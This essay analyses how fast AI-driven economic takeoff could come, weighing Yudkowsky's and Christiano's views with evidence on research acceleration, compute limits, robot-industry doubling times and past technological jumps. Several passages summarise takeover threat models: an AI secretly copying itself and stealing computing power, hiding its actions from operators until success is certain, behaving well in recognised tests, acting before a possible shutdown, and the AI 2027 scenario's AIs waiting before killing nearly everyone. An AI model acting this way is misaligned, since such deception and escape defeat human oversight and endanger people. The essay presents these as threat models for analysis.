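*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text from OpenAI's own code. The best fit was two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Reducing loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old pace and about five months at the new one. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the resources used in training, would have predicted a slowdown.

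The "seven times" figure is high partly because the earlier rate was slow. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released about a year apart or less. At the fitted rate of 0.022 a year, that drop would have taken almost four years, so most of the later models before 2026 must have improved very little on GPT-4 by this measure. The 2026 pace is still faster than the pace between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, probably about twice as fast.

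Loss figures also don't show whether an improvement came from more chips, better data, people's ideas or AI's ideas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who thought that much of the acceleration in AI research came from using computing power more efficiently rather than using more of it. That would fit the feedback loop, and GDP misses this kind of progress. OpenAI wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which suggests that the company expects AI to contribute much more than it has so far.

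### Whether AI can choose good experiments

Research involves deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, as well as writing code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested these decisions separately from coding. The model or person being tested described each experiment in words, and the same AI programmer always wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100 chip and 120 hours in total. The eight tasks covered work such as choosing training data and adjusting trained models.

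Jaffe and Sherburn held the models to a demanding standard. They recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and paid them to read up on the subject before starting. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. A model that reached the same result with half the computing scored 2.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth of what the experts cost on average. The best models' scores had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

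Models were reaching good answers much sooner, but their best answers were improving no faster than before. Measured by the quality of the finished work, regardless of computing used, their performance kept doubling about every 14.6 months throughout. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks that give quick, clear feedback, which much research does not provide.

Models do worse when there is no score to check against. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other researchers. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the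 broad directions but did far worse on concrete methods. That comparison rewards predicting what people will do, so a good idea that nobody had tried could score badly. Still, these results suggest that AI is better at running a research project than at choosing one.

### The shortage of computing power for experiments

Faster thinking may not speed up research much if testing each idea takes a lot of computing power. A laboratory with ten times as many ideas and the same number of chips will spend most of its time waiting for results.

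Cotra estimated how much AI would have to increase researchers' output to double the rate of AI progress. Suppose software and computing power each contributed half of past progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast for total progress to double, since (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. Suppose also that the rate of software progress depends equally on researchers' work and on computing for experiments, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Tripling that rate with the same computing then takes 3² = 9 times as much work from researchers. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra put the increase at 4 to 9 times, rising to perhaps 10 after several months as the easier discoveries ran out.

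Anthropic staff informally estimated that AI made them about 12 times faster. But METR (2026) had warned in May that a similar staff survey was weak evidence, partly because its sample was small and accurate answers are hard to get. Programmers in METR's 2025 trial had believed AI was helping them when it was slowing them down.

If ideas and experiments are harder to substitute for each other, the same increase in work achieves much less. The next table gives ideas and experiments equal weight and keeps computing power fixed.

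| Researchers' work | Software progress, elasticity 0.5 | Software progress, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times as much | 1.6 | 2 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 2 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited |

With an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of AI labour could more than double the pace of software progress, and the loop would soon stall unless companies bought more chips. A strong version of the compute objection therefore supports Christiano's view, because it ties AI progress to purchases that would appear in GDP.

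AI can also reduce the amount of computing that research needs. Choosing experiments 2.3 times as efficiently, the advantage Jaffe and Sherburn measured, has the same effect as running the same experiments in less than half the time. If that advantage carried over to a laboratory's own research, ten times the work and 2.3 times the effective computing would raise software progress 3.7-fold, even with an elasticity of 0.5. Assuming that it carries over is generous, because a task that fits on one chip differs a lot from planning a training run on many thousands.

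Anthropic's code output gives some evidence on a related bottleneck, the time people spend on work other than coding. The company reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. In a calculation METR (2026) published in July, its researcher Thomas Kwa showed that if researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could only double their code output. The reported eightfold increase rules out a bottleneck that strict.

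According to Kwa, coding may have become at least 23 times faster, which would have freed researchers to do other work and made them 2.75 times as productive overall. Alternatively, it may have become only 4.2 times faster, with researchers spending nearly twice as much time on it. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had probably more than doubled each researcher's productivity, though others at METR disagreed. The calculation may overstate the gain if much of the extra code is less useful than the code people used to write by hand.

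Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence that computing power has not yet stopped the loop, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how close any of them is.

### The argument that broad automation matters more

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett raised a different objection for Epoch AI in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), arguing that people who expect AI to change the world mainly through research overestimate how much research contributes to growth. The US spends about 3.5% of its GDP on research and development, while wages make up roughly two-thirds of GDP. Even large improvements in research may therefore be worth less than AI that does ordinary work across the economy. Much past growth also came from adding machines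 and buildings, which better ideas alone do not provide.

Erdil and Barnett also doubted that AI would automate research first. A researcher has to plan over months, work with colleagues, notice faulty equipment or data, and judge what is worth doing. An AI with all those abilities could probably do a large share of other jobs too. Companies would then already be earning a lot from selling it, and growth would have started to rise before research was fully automated. On this point, their argument supports Christiano's side.

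The argument about value is convincing, but it does little to weaken Yudkowsky's prediction. That prediction requires research to produce a very capable system, whether or not the research adds much to GDP along the way. A discovery that lets a laboratory train a dangerous model could be worth almost nothing to the economy in the year the laboratory makes it.

The claim about order is more important, and the evidence from 2026 is mostly against it. Davidson assumed that AI would find cognitive work in hardware and software research somewhat easier to automate than work in the wider economy. AI now seems to have roughly doubled the pace of progress at one leading developer, while only about a quarter of US businesses use it at all. But the automation is only partial, and people still choose most of the research directions, perhaps because AI has done poorly at judging proposals. Erdil and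 Barnett could still be right that the last parts of a researcher's job will be as hard to automate as the last parts of anyone else's, which would give the rest of the economy time to catch up.

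## Whether a sudden takeoff could escape the limits on growth

Faster research could give a developer a far more capable system within a few years, but that system would still face building permits, clinical trials and overloaded power grids. If these can stop a very good AI from raising output much, they might stop a better one too.

Yudkowsky's prediction has a consistency problem because it requires limits strong enough to keep economic growth near 3% while AI is merely useful, but weak enough to fail almost completely soon afterwards. If the limits weaken gradually as AI improves, growth should rise gradually too, as Christiano expects, and if they never weaken, there will be no takeoff.

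### Yudkowsky's answer

In Yudkowsky's view, licensing, slow adoption and slow sectors limit the effects of AI only when it works through people, as commercial AI does.

A capable enough AI system could stop relying on people to act for it. In one scenario Yudkowsky sketched, an AI secretly copies itself elsewhere on the internet, steals computing power and improves until it is far beyond human ability. He stressed that his view did not depend on those details. Such a system could then build molecular machinery, meaning microscopic devices that assemble materials and copy themselves, roughly as bacteria do. Nobody would have to approve, buy or operate these devices. Yudkowsky wrote that world GDP "wants to stay on a track", and that an AI with such machinery could leave the track without anything pushing it back.

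He also argued that the limits would fail all at once. Someone with 95% of the technology for an artificial bacterium does not get even 10% of its effect, because the bacterium cannot yet copy itself. Secrecy works similarly. An AI that could hide only 95% of its actions from its operators would expect them to catch it, so it would not act until it was sure of hiding everything. The operators might therefore see no small rebellions before the large one.

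This answer is logically consistent, but it rests on three factual premises. The AI must be able to act outside human institutions, it must gain physical means quickly, and experiments, energy and materials must not slow it down much.

### Acting outside human institutions

Erdil and Besiroglu take explosive growth seriously, but they doubt that AI would start a separate economy. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Besiroglu said it would be much more efficient for AI to use existing supply chains and markets than to set up on an island somewhere. Erdil pointed out that the chip industry, which AI depends on, draws materials from all over the world. An independent AI economy would have to rebuild that industry first. He accepted that machines could build more machines in an economy much smaller than the world's, though probably not in one as small as a single city of robot factories in a desert.

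The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, relayed Kokotajlo's reply that Spanish conquerors in the Americas and the East India Company in India took power even though they relied heavily on local labour. An AI could likewise use human institutions until it no longer needed them.

That is a good reply about control, but it weakens the case for flat growth. An AI that orders parts, hires workers and builds factories through the market adds to GDP while it does so. Yudkowsky's prediction holds only if the AI skips this stage or finishes it within a few months.

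Governments might also lift the limits themselves, which would resolve the consistency problem without any rebellion. Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), argued in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a ban on robot labour would be very hard to sustain, because if output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much as its rival, including weapons. Erdil said on the podcast that people judge the strength of regulation by housing, nuclear power and supersonic flight, where the gains from deregulation are much smaller than the gains from automating labour.

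Larger gains would probably win over some governments, especially those that fear a rival's army. But larger job losses would create more opponents, as robotaxis already have on a small scale in New York. If a long refusal ended in a change of mind, the resulting shift could itself be abrupt. Christiano told Yudkowsky that a hard takeoff was very likely if people, for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities, would not or could not use it to speed up AI research, and then one day became willing.

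### How fast machines could build machines

On the podcast, Besiroglu compared talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion. Engines did become much more powerful, but farming, transport, law, finance and cities also changed, and growth needed all of those changes. Similarly, very intelligent AI would be one of many inputs to growth. Erdil gave the example of an army with excellent leaders but only 100 soldiers, which could not accomplish much.

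The comparison has a weakness because a very capable AI, unlike a steam engine, could work on improving whichever input was scarcest, such as finance or transport. It would still have to build things to do so, and researchers have tried to estimate how long that would take.

Binder's estimate assumes that robots and computers can do all the work in industry. Suppose machines worth $100 can make $70 worth of new machines a year, after covering wear, materials and energy. If their owners continuously reinvest everything, the stock doubles in about a year. Binder made this kind of calculation for 402 US industries at once, using 2017 government tables that record what each industry buys from every other. *AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1*, from the series behind the article, calls the result a maximum growth rate, because the modeled economy makes mostly machinery, materials and energy and consumes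 very little.

The estimated doubling time for the economy was roughly a year, or well under two years after allowing for construction time. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder assumed that firms could change their methods to suit robots, for example by running factories harder and putting up cheaper, short-lived buildings. This reduced the central estimate of the doubling time to between four and eight months.

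Some people consider much shorter doubling times possible. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between two members of the research group Forethought, covers the case for doubling every week. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Alexander and Romeo Dean, has a speculative appendix on engineered algae that double twice a day. The table shows how long a sector that starts at a thousandth of world output would take to double ten times and so equal today's whole economy.

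| Assumption | Doubling time | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| World economy at its recent pace | About 20 years | 200 years |
| Binder, present methods | 1 year | 10 years |
| Binder, methods suited to robots | 4–8 months | 3–7 years |
| Weekly doubling | 1 week | 10 weeks |
| Engineered algae | Half a day | 5 days |

Only the expansions in the last two rows are fast enough for statisticians to miss entirely. In the other rows, robots and factories would show up in GDP for years if their products kept most of their value. But Binder declined to convert physical output into GDP because prices would change too much.

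If the condition holds and the rest of the economy grows at 3% a year, the outcome of Christiano's doubling test depends on small differences in how fast the robot sector doubles. If it doubles every eight months, total output more than doubles over the four years before its first one-year doubling begins, so takeoff is slow by his definition. If it doubles every four months, total output rises by only about 31% over those four years, so takeoff is fast. The dividing line is a doubling time of about seven months, and most of Binder's later range is shorter than that.

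Growth would be slower in the early years than these rates suggest, because few robots exist and the machine tools to make more are scarce. Binder expected overall production to take several years to double from its present level, and electricity generation to take about four. Prices of physical goods would rise at first as investors outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* gives two reasons why physical growth would lag behind AI research. Robot technology doubles in efficiency perhaps every one to four years, while AI algorithms do so every year or less. Robots also take longer to make more robots than AI takes to make better AI.

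People could do much of the early work under AI direction. According to *The Industrial Explosion*, more productive workers might double physical output, better-run organisations might triple it, and more manual workers might double it again. Together these would raise output about tenfold, or about 26% a year if the rise took ten years. But this stage needs employers and workers to follow an AI's instructions, so every limit that holds back ordinary AI also applies to it.

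The most abrupt version of Yudkowsky's prediction therefore depends on molecular machinery. Bacteria can double in hours, which proves that fast self-copying machinery is possible but not that an AI could quickly design a version that does industrial work. Yudkowsky pointed out that early humans escaped the limits of the savanna when they began to increase their own food supply. Yet people started farming only about 10,000 years ago, long after their brains had reached modern size. He regards 10,000 years as very short compared with evolution, equivalent to perhaps a month in the development of AI, but that conversion may not hold for physical work.

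As in Jones's hacking example, AI could do enormous harm without its own means of production, which it would need only to survive and grow afterwards. An AI facing possible shutdown or a rival might act before it had them, so slow industrial growth does not rule out a sudden disaster in a flat economy.

### Experiments, energy and materials

Besiroglu and Erdil doubt that thinking alone can replace trial and error. On the podcast, Erdil said that Thomas Edison understood that a hot wire glows but had to test many filaments to find one that lasted. Few homes had electricity, so he also had to build power stations and lines. Besiroglu added that nobody twenty years ago had a design for the solar panels of 2025, because manufacturers learned by making them.

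Even *AI 2027* assumes that experiments would slow AI research considerably. In its scenario for September 2027, the leading company runs 300,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher at about 50 times human thinking speed, the equivalent of 15 million researchers. Algorithms still improve only about 50 times as fast as before, because experiments need computing power. AI may be able to simulate some physical experiments and run many others at once, but testing whether a material lasts a year may still take a year.

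Energy is a tighter limit than minerals. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* compares sectors by payback time, which is how long a sector's equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers use. Energy has the longest payback time with current technology, and the slowest essential sector limits how fast the economy can grow. If energy's payback time were two years, for example, the economy could not double in less than about 17 months.

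Binder found that even large increases in the cost of mining would do little to slow growth, because mining is only about 1% of output. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. At present costs, an economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, an interview with Binder, also covers thermodynamic limits on the speed of physical growth.

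These physical limits would not keep growth at 3%, since even doubling every two years means growing 41% a year, but they would prevent a factory-based economy from transforming the world in days. The headline rates also assume that robots can do all the necessary work. Binder argued that a few exceptions would matter little, because if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. That seems optimistic if the remaining task needs rare skills or a licence.

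### The order of events in *AI 2027*

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander separates bottlenecks to AI progress, such as computing power, from bottlenecks to automation, such as regulation and the time needed to build factories. If both are strong, AI and the economy improve together over decades. *AI 2027* mainly disputes that the bottlenecks to AI progress are strong, so its AI becomes superhuman before it has changed the economy much. The table follows the ending in which the United States and China keep racing.

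| Date in the scenario | AI research | Economy and control |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI makes software progress 1.5 times as fast | Little visible effect |
| September–October 2027 | Algorithms improve about 50 times as fast | AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024; unemployment is about 1 point higher than a year before |
| December 2027 | AI is far beyond the best human researchers | GDP is "ballooning"; people probably lose their last chance to keep control |
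| 2028 | AI is far beyond people in every field | Special zones with few regulations; a million new robots a month by the end of the year |
| 2030 | | AI can survive without people and kills nearly all of them |

In the scenario, fast growth begins more than two years before the killing, which is closer to Christiano's forecast than to Yudkowsky's. But GDP rises sharply only in about the month when people lose any realistic chance to keep control, so the rise is nearly useless as a warning. The scenario supports Yudkowsky on this practical point.

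The AI also has a reason to allow the boom. It could attempt a coup in late 2027, but people could still switch it off, so it works through politicians, investors and the army. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the AIs are in no rush and want to be almost certain they can survive on their own. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* also says they wait until they have automated enough of the economy.

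The scenario's robot economy would double in about a year on its own, and faster while it can buy supplies from people. Its authors note in support that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. This is weak evidence because the factory uses steel, electronics and machine tools from other factories. Binder's calculation is better evidence because it includes those suppliers, and it gives a similar figure. The scenario also assumes that superintelligent managers convert factories about five times as fast as the United States did in the Second World War, which its authors call a guess.

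Since publication, the authors have changed their dates and their model of research more than they have changed this order of events. Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time the scenario came out. He later forecast when AI companies would rather lose all their human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

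*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that by the middle of 2026 real progress was running at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the boom that the scenario places in December 2027 would begin in late 2028. The update also adds the time developers need to retrain models after each improvement, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

Their forecasts now explicitly assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, without government action to slow it, so they are poor evidence on whether laws would slow AI. The comparison with reality also mostly covers capabilities, computing power, revenue and security, because the boom is predicted for a date that has not yet arrived.

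### Three outcomes that begin alike

Three outcomes could follow a period of flat growth in which AI is useful but limited. In the first, which Yudkowsky expects, output stays flat until an AI escapes human control. In the second, output stays flat until AI can do most work or governments lift the main restrictions, then grows explosively while people remain in charge. In the third, the bottlenecks persist, AI spreads over decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, and there is no takeoff.

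To see how similar the early figures could be, suppose ordinary world output grows 3% a year. In the first outcome, people lose control at the start of the seventh year. In the second, an automated sector starts at 0.01% of output and doubles every year, and its products keep their value.

| Outcome | Growth in year 1 | Year 6 | Year 8 | Year 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat output, then loss of control | 3.0% | 3.0% | No statistics | No statistics |
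| Flat output, then explosive growth under human control | 3.0% | 3.3% | 4.0% | 15.5% |
| Lasting bottlenecks and no takeoff | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

For six years, the growth rates in the rows differ by less than world growth normally varies from year to year. Even 4% growth in the eighth year could be mistaken for an ordinary good year. If the automated sector doubled every four months, growth would reach 7% in the third year, so the outcomes would be hard to tell apart for a shorter time.

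Fast growth would not show who was in control either. *AI 2027* has two endings with similar industrial booms. In one, the leading company slows down and makes its AI safe, and in the other, nearly everyone dies.

Robot production, orders for power plants and new exemptions from regulation would show earlier than GDP whether growth was becoming explosive or bottlenecks were lasting. They would give little warning of the outcome Yudkowsky describes, in which the AI needs none of them. Tests of what AI does when it believes nobody is watching are more directly relevant to that outcome, but his argument about secrecy implies that the most dangerous system would behave well in any test it recognised.

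## The argument that profitable AI must transform the economy first

Christiano, Cotra and Shulman doubted that growth would stay near 3% until the last moment, because companies could make money from AI long before any system was able to escape human control. Christiano's 2018 essay starts from the idea that a worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, and that a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as large an effect. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

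1. Before anyone can build an extremely powerful AI, someone can build a slightly weaker one.
2. The weaker AI is nearly as useful.
3. Investors see how much money it could make and pay for it early.
4. Its owners put it to use.
5. Its use raises world output.

The argument works only if all five hold. If each had an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones did, there would be about a one-in-three chance that all five hold. However, they don't have to hold for every AI product. A failure in housing or medicine matters little if factories and software firms make up for it.

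Christiano imagined a company that could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, he argued, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to spend half as much on an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and to collect enormous profits until the stronger one arrived. He reasoned similarly that anyone who could buy a decisive military advantage could have bought a fairly large one earlier for less.

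If the final system costs $10 billion, the earlier one costs $5 billion and pays for itself in six months by earning profits at a rate of $10 billion a year. Such an AI would be an excellent investment but would barely change GDP, because $5 billion of profit is about 0.005% of world output, which was roughly $100 trillion in 2021.

Shulman's version allows less time between human-level AI and takeoff. In his conversation with Yudkowsky, he expected broadly human-level AI to bring takeoff within a year, but thought AI would produce "tons of economic value" before that. An AI that reasons worse than a person can still be very profitable, because it can learn from far more cases than anyone sees in a lifetime. Shulman also expected the economic effect to accelerate as AI improved, since later systems could manage their own deployment with less human help. The weaknesses that kept AI from fully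 automating AI research would also limit it elsewhere, but more in some fields than in others.

Davidson's best guess in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* was that training AGI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, closing that gap would take four years. Davidson interpolated everything between those two points, so his model assumes the first two premises and can't be used to test them.

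### Thresholds in what a system can do

Yudkowsky granted that some precursor always exists, but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. He asked which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas before Amazon and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value, and which currency handled a tenth of Bitcoin's transactions a year before Bitcoin. His main examples of thresholds were nuclear reactions, the first aeroplane and the human brain.

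The first self-sustaining nuclear reactor started up in a Chicago squash court in 1942. Yudkowsky noted that the pile had been almost critical an hour earlier. If each neutron leads on average to *k* more, the number of neutrons is multiplied by *k*^*n* after *n* generations. Over 10,000 generations, the number falls to about 0.005% of its starting value if *k* is 0.999 and grows about 22,000-fold if *k* is 1.001.

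For AI, the length of a generation matters as much as the threshold. Neutron generations last a small fraction of a second. If each round of AI research took a month and made AI 0.1% better at research, its research ability would take 58 years to double. Growth after crossing the threshold is sudden only if the rounds are very short or the gain per round quickly rises well above the minimum needed to cross it.

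Christiano proposed to measure how long a given AI, working alone, would need to improve itself explosively. He guessed that this time might halve every year. An AI that needed a month would then arrive about five years before one that needed a day, so the slower one would take off first. Cotra suggested that an AI below some level of ability would never take off, however long it ran, and that Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about the first system above that level. Yudkowsky expected it to need little time, while Christiano expected it to need a great deal and later systems to need steadily less. Christiano thought this was probably their main disagreement.

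Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about what the history of the aeroplane shows. Yudkowsky pointed out that the Wright brothers' earlier machines were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. Cotra replied on Christiano's behalf that the first flight had almost no effect on the travel industry, and that aircraft became important only after decades of investment. The smooth change was in something many people were trying to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile. On this view, AI has already had the equivalent of its first flight and is now in the long period of improvement. Yudkowsky answered that he was thinking of a machine that bypasses the economy, while Christiano was thinking of an industry inside it.

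Chimpanzees are the hardest case for Christiano because their brains closely resemble human brains, yet they have achieved nothing like a Moon landing. He replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers do select for it, so an AI at a comparable stage would be worth far more than a chimpanzee. Yudkowsky thought this reply missed what the case shows about intelligence. He argued that evolution made fairly small changes to a brain that worked for chimpanzee tasks and got one that could also do nuclear physics, so AI developers could stumble on a similarly small change with a similarly large effect.

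Part of this depends on whether people are cleverer than other animals mainly because they have more neurons. If so, AI should improve gradually as developers build larger models. Yudkowsky asked why elephants, with their much larger brains, had not become as intelligent as people. Part of the answer, by Shulman's figures, is that an elephant's cortex has twice the mass of a human's but only a third as many neurons. Shulman thought the biological evidence fitted the view that size and experience matter most, but did not conclusively prove it.

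### Opportunities that investors miss

The third premise holds only if investors notice how much AI could earn. Yudkowsky borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's idea of "secrets", which are important things that people could find out but few know. If the best route to AGI is a secret, one team could spend $1 billion on it before anyone else has spent $100 million. No earlier product from that route would have made anyone rich, because nobody else had pursued it.

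He doubted that investors are alert enough to prevent this. In September 2021, markets fell sharply over the debts of Evergrande, a Chinese property developer, several weeks after he had read about its troubles. Investors had also reacted late to Covid-19 and to the mortgage crisis. Far more people can trade shares than can build advanced AI, so he saw no reason to expect AI investment to be better informed. Christiano noted that the market had fallen 1.5% between Friday's close and Tuesday's opening, after drifting down 2.5% in the preceding two weeks.

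Christiano responded to the idea of secrets by arguing that most valuable improvements take a lot of work, and that more people look for an improvement when it is worth more. Large jumps should therefore come mainly in areas where few people have invested.

Christiano's example was the board game Go. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength. DeepMind's AlphaZero stood about 3,200 points above a program from 2012, a gain that would have taken 16 years at the old pace. Christiano's best guess, after allowing for extra computing power and problems with the measurements, was that DeepMind had got about ten years ahead of the trend. He attributed the jump to a large, well-funded laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had set the records.

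Yudkowsky interpreted the same case differently. Companies were already investing billions in better software when DeepMind built its Go program, but hardly any of that money went into Go. He thought a trillion dollars could similarly go into AI while the decisive system came from a neglected area of the field. He could also imagine it coming from a heavily funded area, but thought that was less typical of how technology develops.

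The two men came close to a usable test when Christiano said he would be surprised if one clever idea helped more than quadrupling spending on computing. Yudkowsky asked about the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models. Christiano checked the 2017 paper that introduced it and found an advantage of about a hundredfold for translating English into German and tenfold for English into French. He conceded that this exceeded his limit, but did not expect further gains that large. He guessed that the figure would be below ten once a field was as crowded as machine translation, and below two for the tasks that transform the economy.

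That concession weakens the third premise. Translation was already a commercial product in 2017, and a single idea still improved it greatly. But translation software did not immediately become worth trillions, and later models built on that idea gained value over several years.

Shulman also argued that Yudkowsky's story depends on a coincidence. Faster feedback from AI to AI research could produce wildly accelerating progress without any secret, but Yudkowsky's story also requires a huge leap in algorithms, of a kind rare in computer science, just as the feedback begins. Shulman called this a "separate, additional miracle". Yudkowsky would say that the leap starts the feedback, so the timing is no coincidence, but the leap itself still has to be likely.

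### How often technologies have jumped

The research group AI Impacts tried to measure how often technologies jump. It wanted to learn whether AI might jump on its way to human level, or cause a jump in something else, such as the share of the world's wealth that one organisation owns (AI Impacts, 2015).

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported on 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs. The researchers extended each past trend as a straight line or an exponential curve and compared every new record with it. For a straight line, the size of a jump in years is

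(new record − level the old trend predicted) / yearly progress on the old trend

If the longest bridge span had been growing by 5 metres a year and a new bridge exceeded the predicted span by 600 metres, the jump would equal 120 years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace then judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to count as "robust".

| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| Clear jumps of more than 100 years | 10 events |
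| Clear jumps of 10 to 100 years | 5 events |
| Jumps of at least 10 years from an unclear trend | 48 events |
| Trends with at least one clear jump of more than 100 years | 32% |
| Average share of a trend's progress that came from such jumps | 14% |

The ten large events were the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the intercontinental missile and a high-temperature superconductor. AI Impacts looked for trends likely to contain jumps and offered rewards for suggestions, so 32% is at best an upper limit for technology in general.

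Several of the largest jumps had little economic value. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled the holds and ran it at a loss for years. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air when the previous record was about one mile, but it had little military value. Of the trends Grace studied, the 16 that measured features of products, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22.

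This pattern fits Christiano's view that progress is smoother in the things people mainly pay for. It does not test that view directly, because Grace left open whether trends jump less when more people work on them. Both AI trends in the study were fairly smooth. Chess programs improved so steadily that a result four years ahead of trend stood out, and AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, was only a few years ahead of trend.

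Whether nuclear weapons were a sudden jump depends on the measure. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful. But Grace found no clear improvement over ordinary explosives in explosive power per dollar, though the estimates were very uncertain. Christiano also pointed out that the bomb came from the country that spent most on weapons. He estimated that the United States accounted for about 35% of world spending on munitions, and the bomb project for a couple of per cent of the total.

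*Observed patterns around major technological advancements* argues that the physics of critical mass also explains only part of the suddenness, because engineers first had to learn to produce uranium and plutonium on a large scale. A reader of that post disagreed and thought it was a mistake to force patterns onto the history of technology.

The first transatlantic flight is better evidence for Yudkowsky. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, a speed that record ocean liners averaged by 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships. But aeroplanes could not fly the 1,600 miles needed until 1919, when they were about four times as fast as the fastest liner. The time to cross the ocean fell suddenly because steady gains in speed did not shorten it until aeroplanes had enough range. AI that improves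 steadily could have a similarly sudden effect if it first has to reach some minimum of reliability or independence. Someone tracking the speed and range of aeroplanes could have foreseen the jump, but that is harder to do when nobody knows where the minimum lies.

### Whether ships and bridges say anything about AI

Yudkowsky did not think bridge lengths had anything to do with AGI. He compared the study to counting, near the dawn of humanity, how often earlier adaptations had helped an animal in many environments at once, and concluding that no species was about to take over the planet.

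Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, argued that the size of a technology's effect depends on how that technology works. If someone in 1800 had learned that a bomb based on unknown physics would one day destroy cities, the history of ship sizes would have been almost no help in estimating its destructive power. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah preferred to start from how often past technologies had sudden large effects. If one in twenty did, Shah would give a new technology a 5% chance and then adjust for whatever was special about it. Entirely new physics would justify a large adjustment, but Shah saw nothing comparable in AI, which looked like ordinary machine learning on a larger scale.

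Bensinger replied that human general intelligence has already transformed the world once, so the record of technologies in general no longer matters much. He compared relying on that record to walking into a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books.

Cotra separated two questions that this exchange had mixed together: how large an effect mature AI would have, and how often a new idea greatly improves something that people are already spending heavily to improve. Christiano agreed that the effect of mature AI would be enormous. The study bears only on the second question. Ships and bridges are weakly relevant to it, because few of the trends had nearly as much funding as AI has. The results don't justify calling sudden jumps "bonkers", as Christiano did. After the study, Grace thought large jumps were more common than she had previously believed, though still not very common.

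### Systems that their owners keep back

A profitable AI affects the economy only if somebody uses it. The law may forbid its use, or the AI may hide what it can do until hiding no longer matters. Yudkowsky also expected sensible developers to avoid transforming the world until they could stop others from destroying it. He thought a laboratory whose AI could design simple molecular machines, but not yet anything that would protect the world, would attract unwelcome attention by demonstrating that ability.

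Rivals limit how long this restraint can last. If a competitor is six months behind, the first laboratory can withhold its system for about six months before the competitor has something similar to sell. Yudkowsky likewise expected someone else to build the fatal system if a careful developer waited too long. Withholding a system can therefore remove the last few months of economic effect, but it removes several years only if one developer is far ahead or every developer decides to wait.

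Release decisions can also make progress look jumpier than it is. Christiano expected the usefulness of programming AI to rise smoothly, except for jumps whose timing depends on when a company chooses to release a new model.

### Why profit is not output

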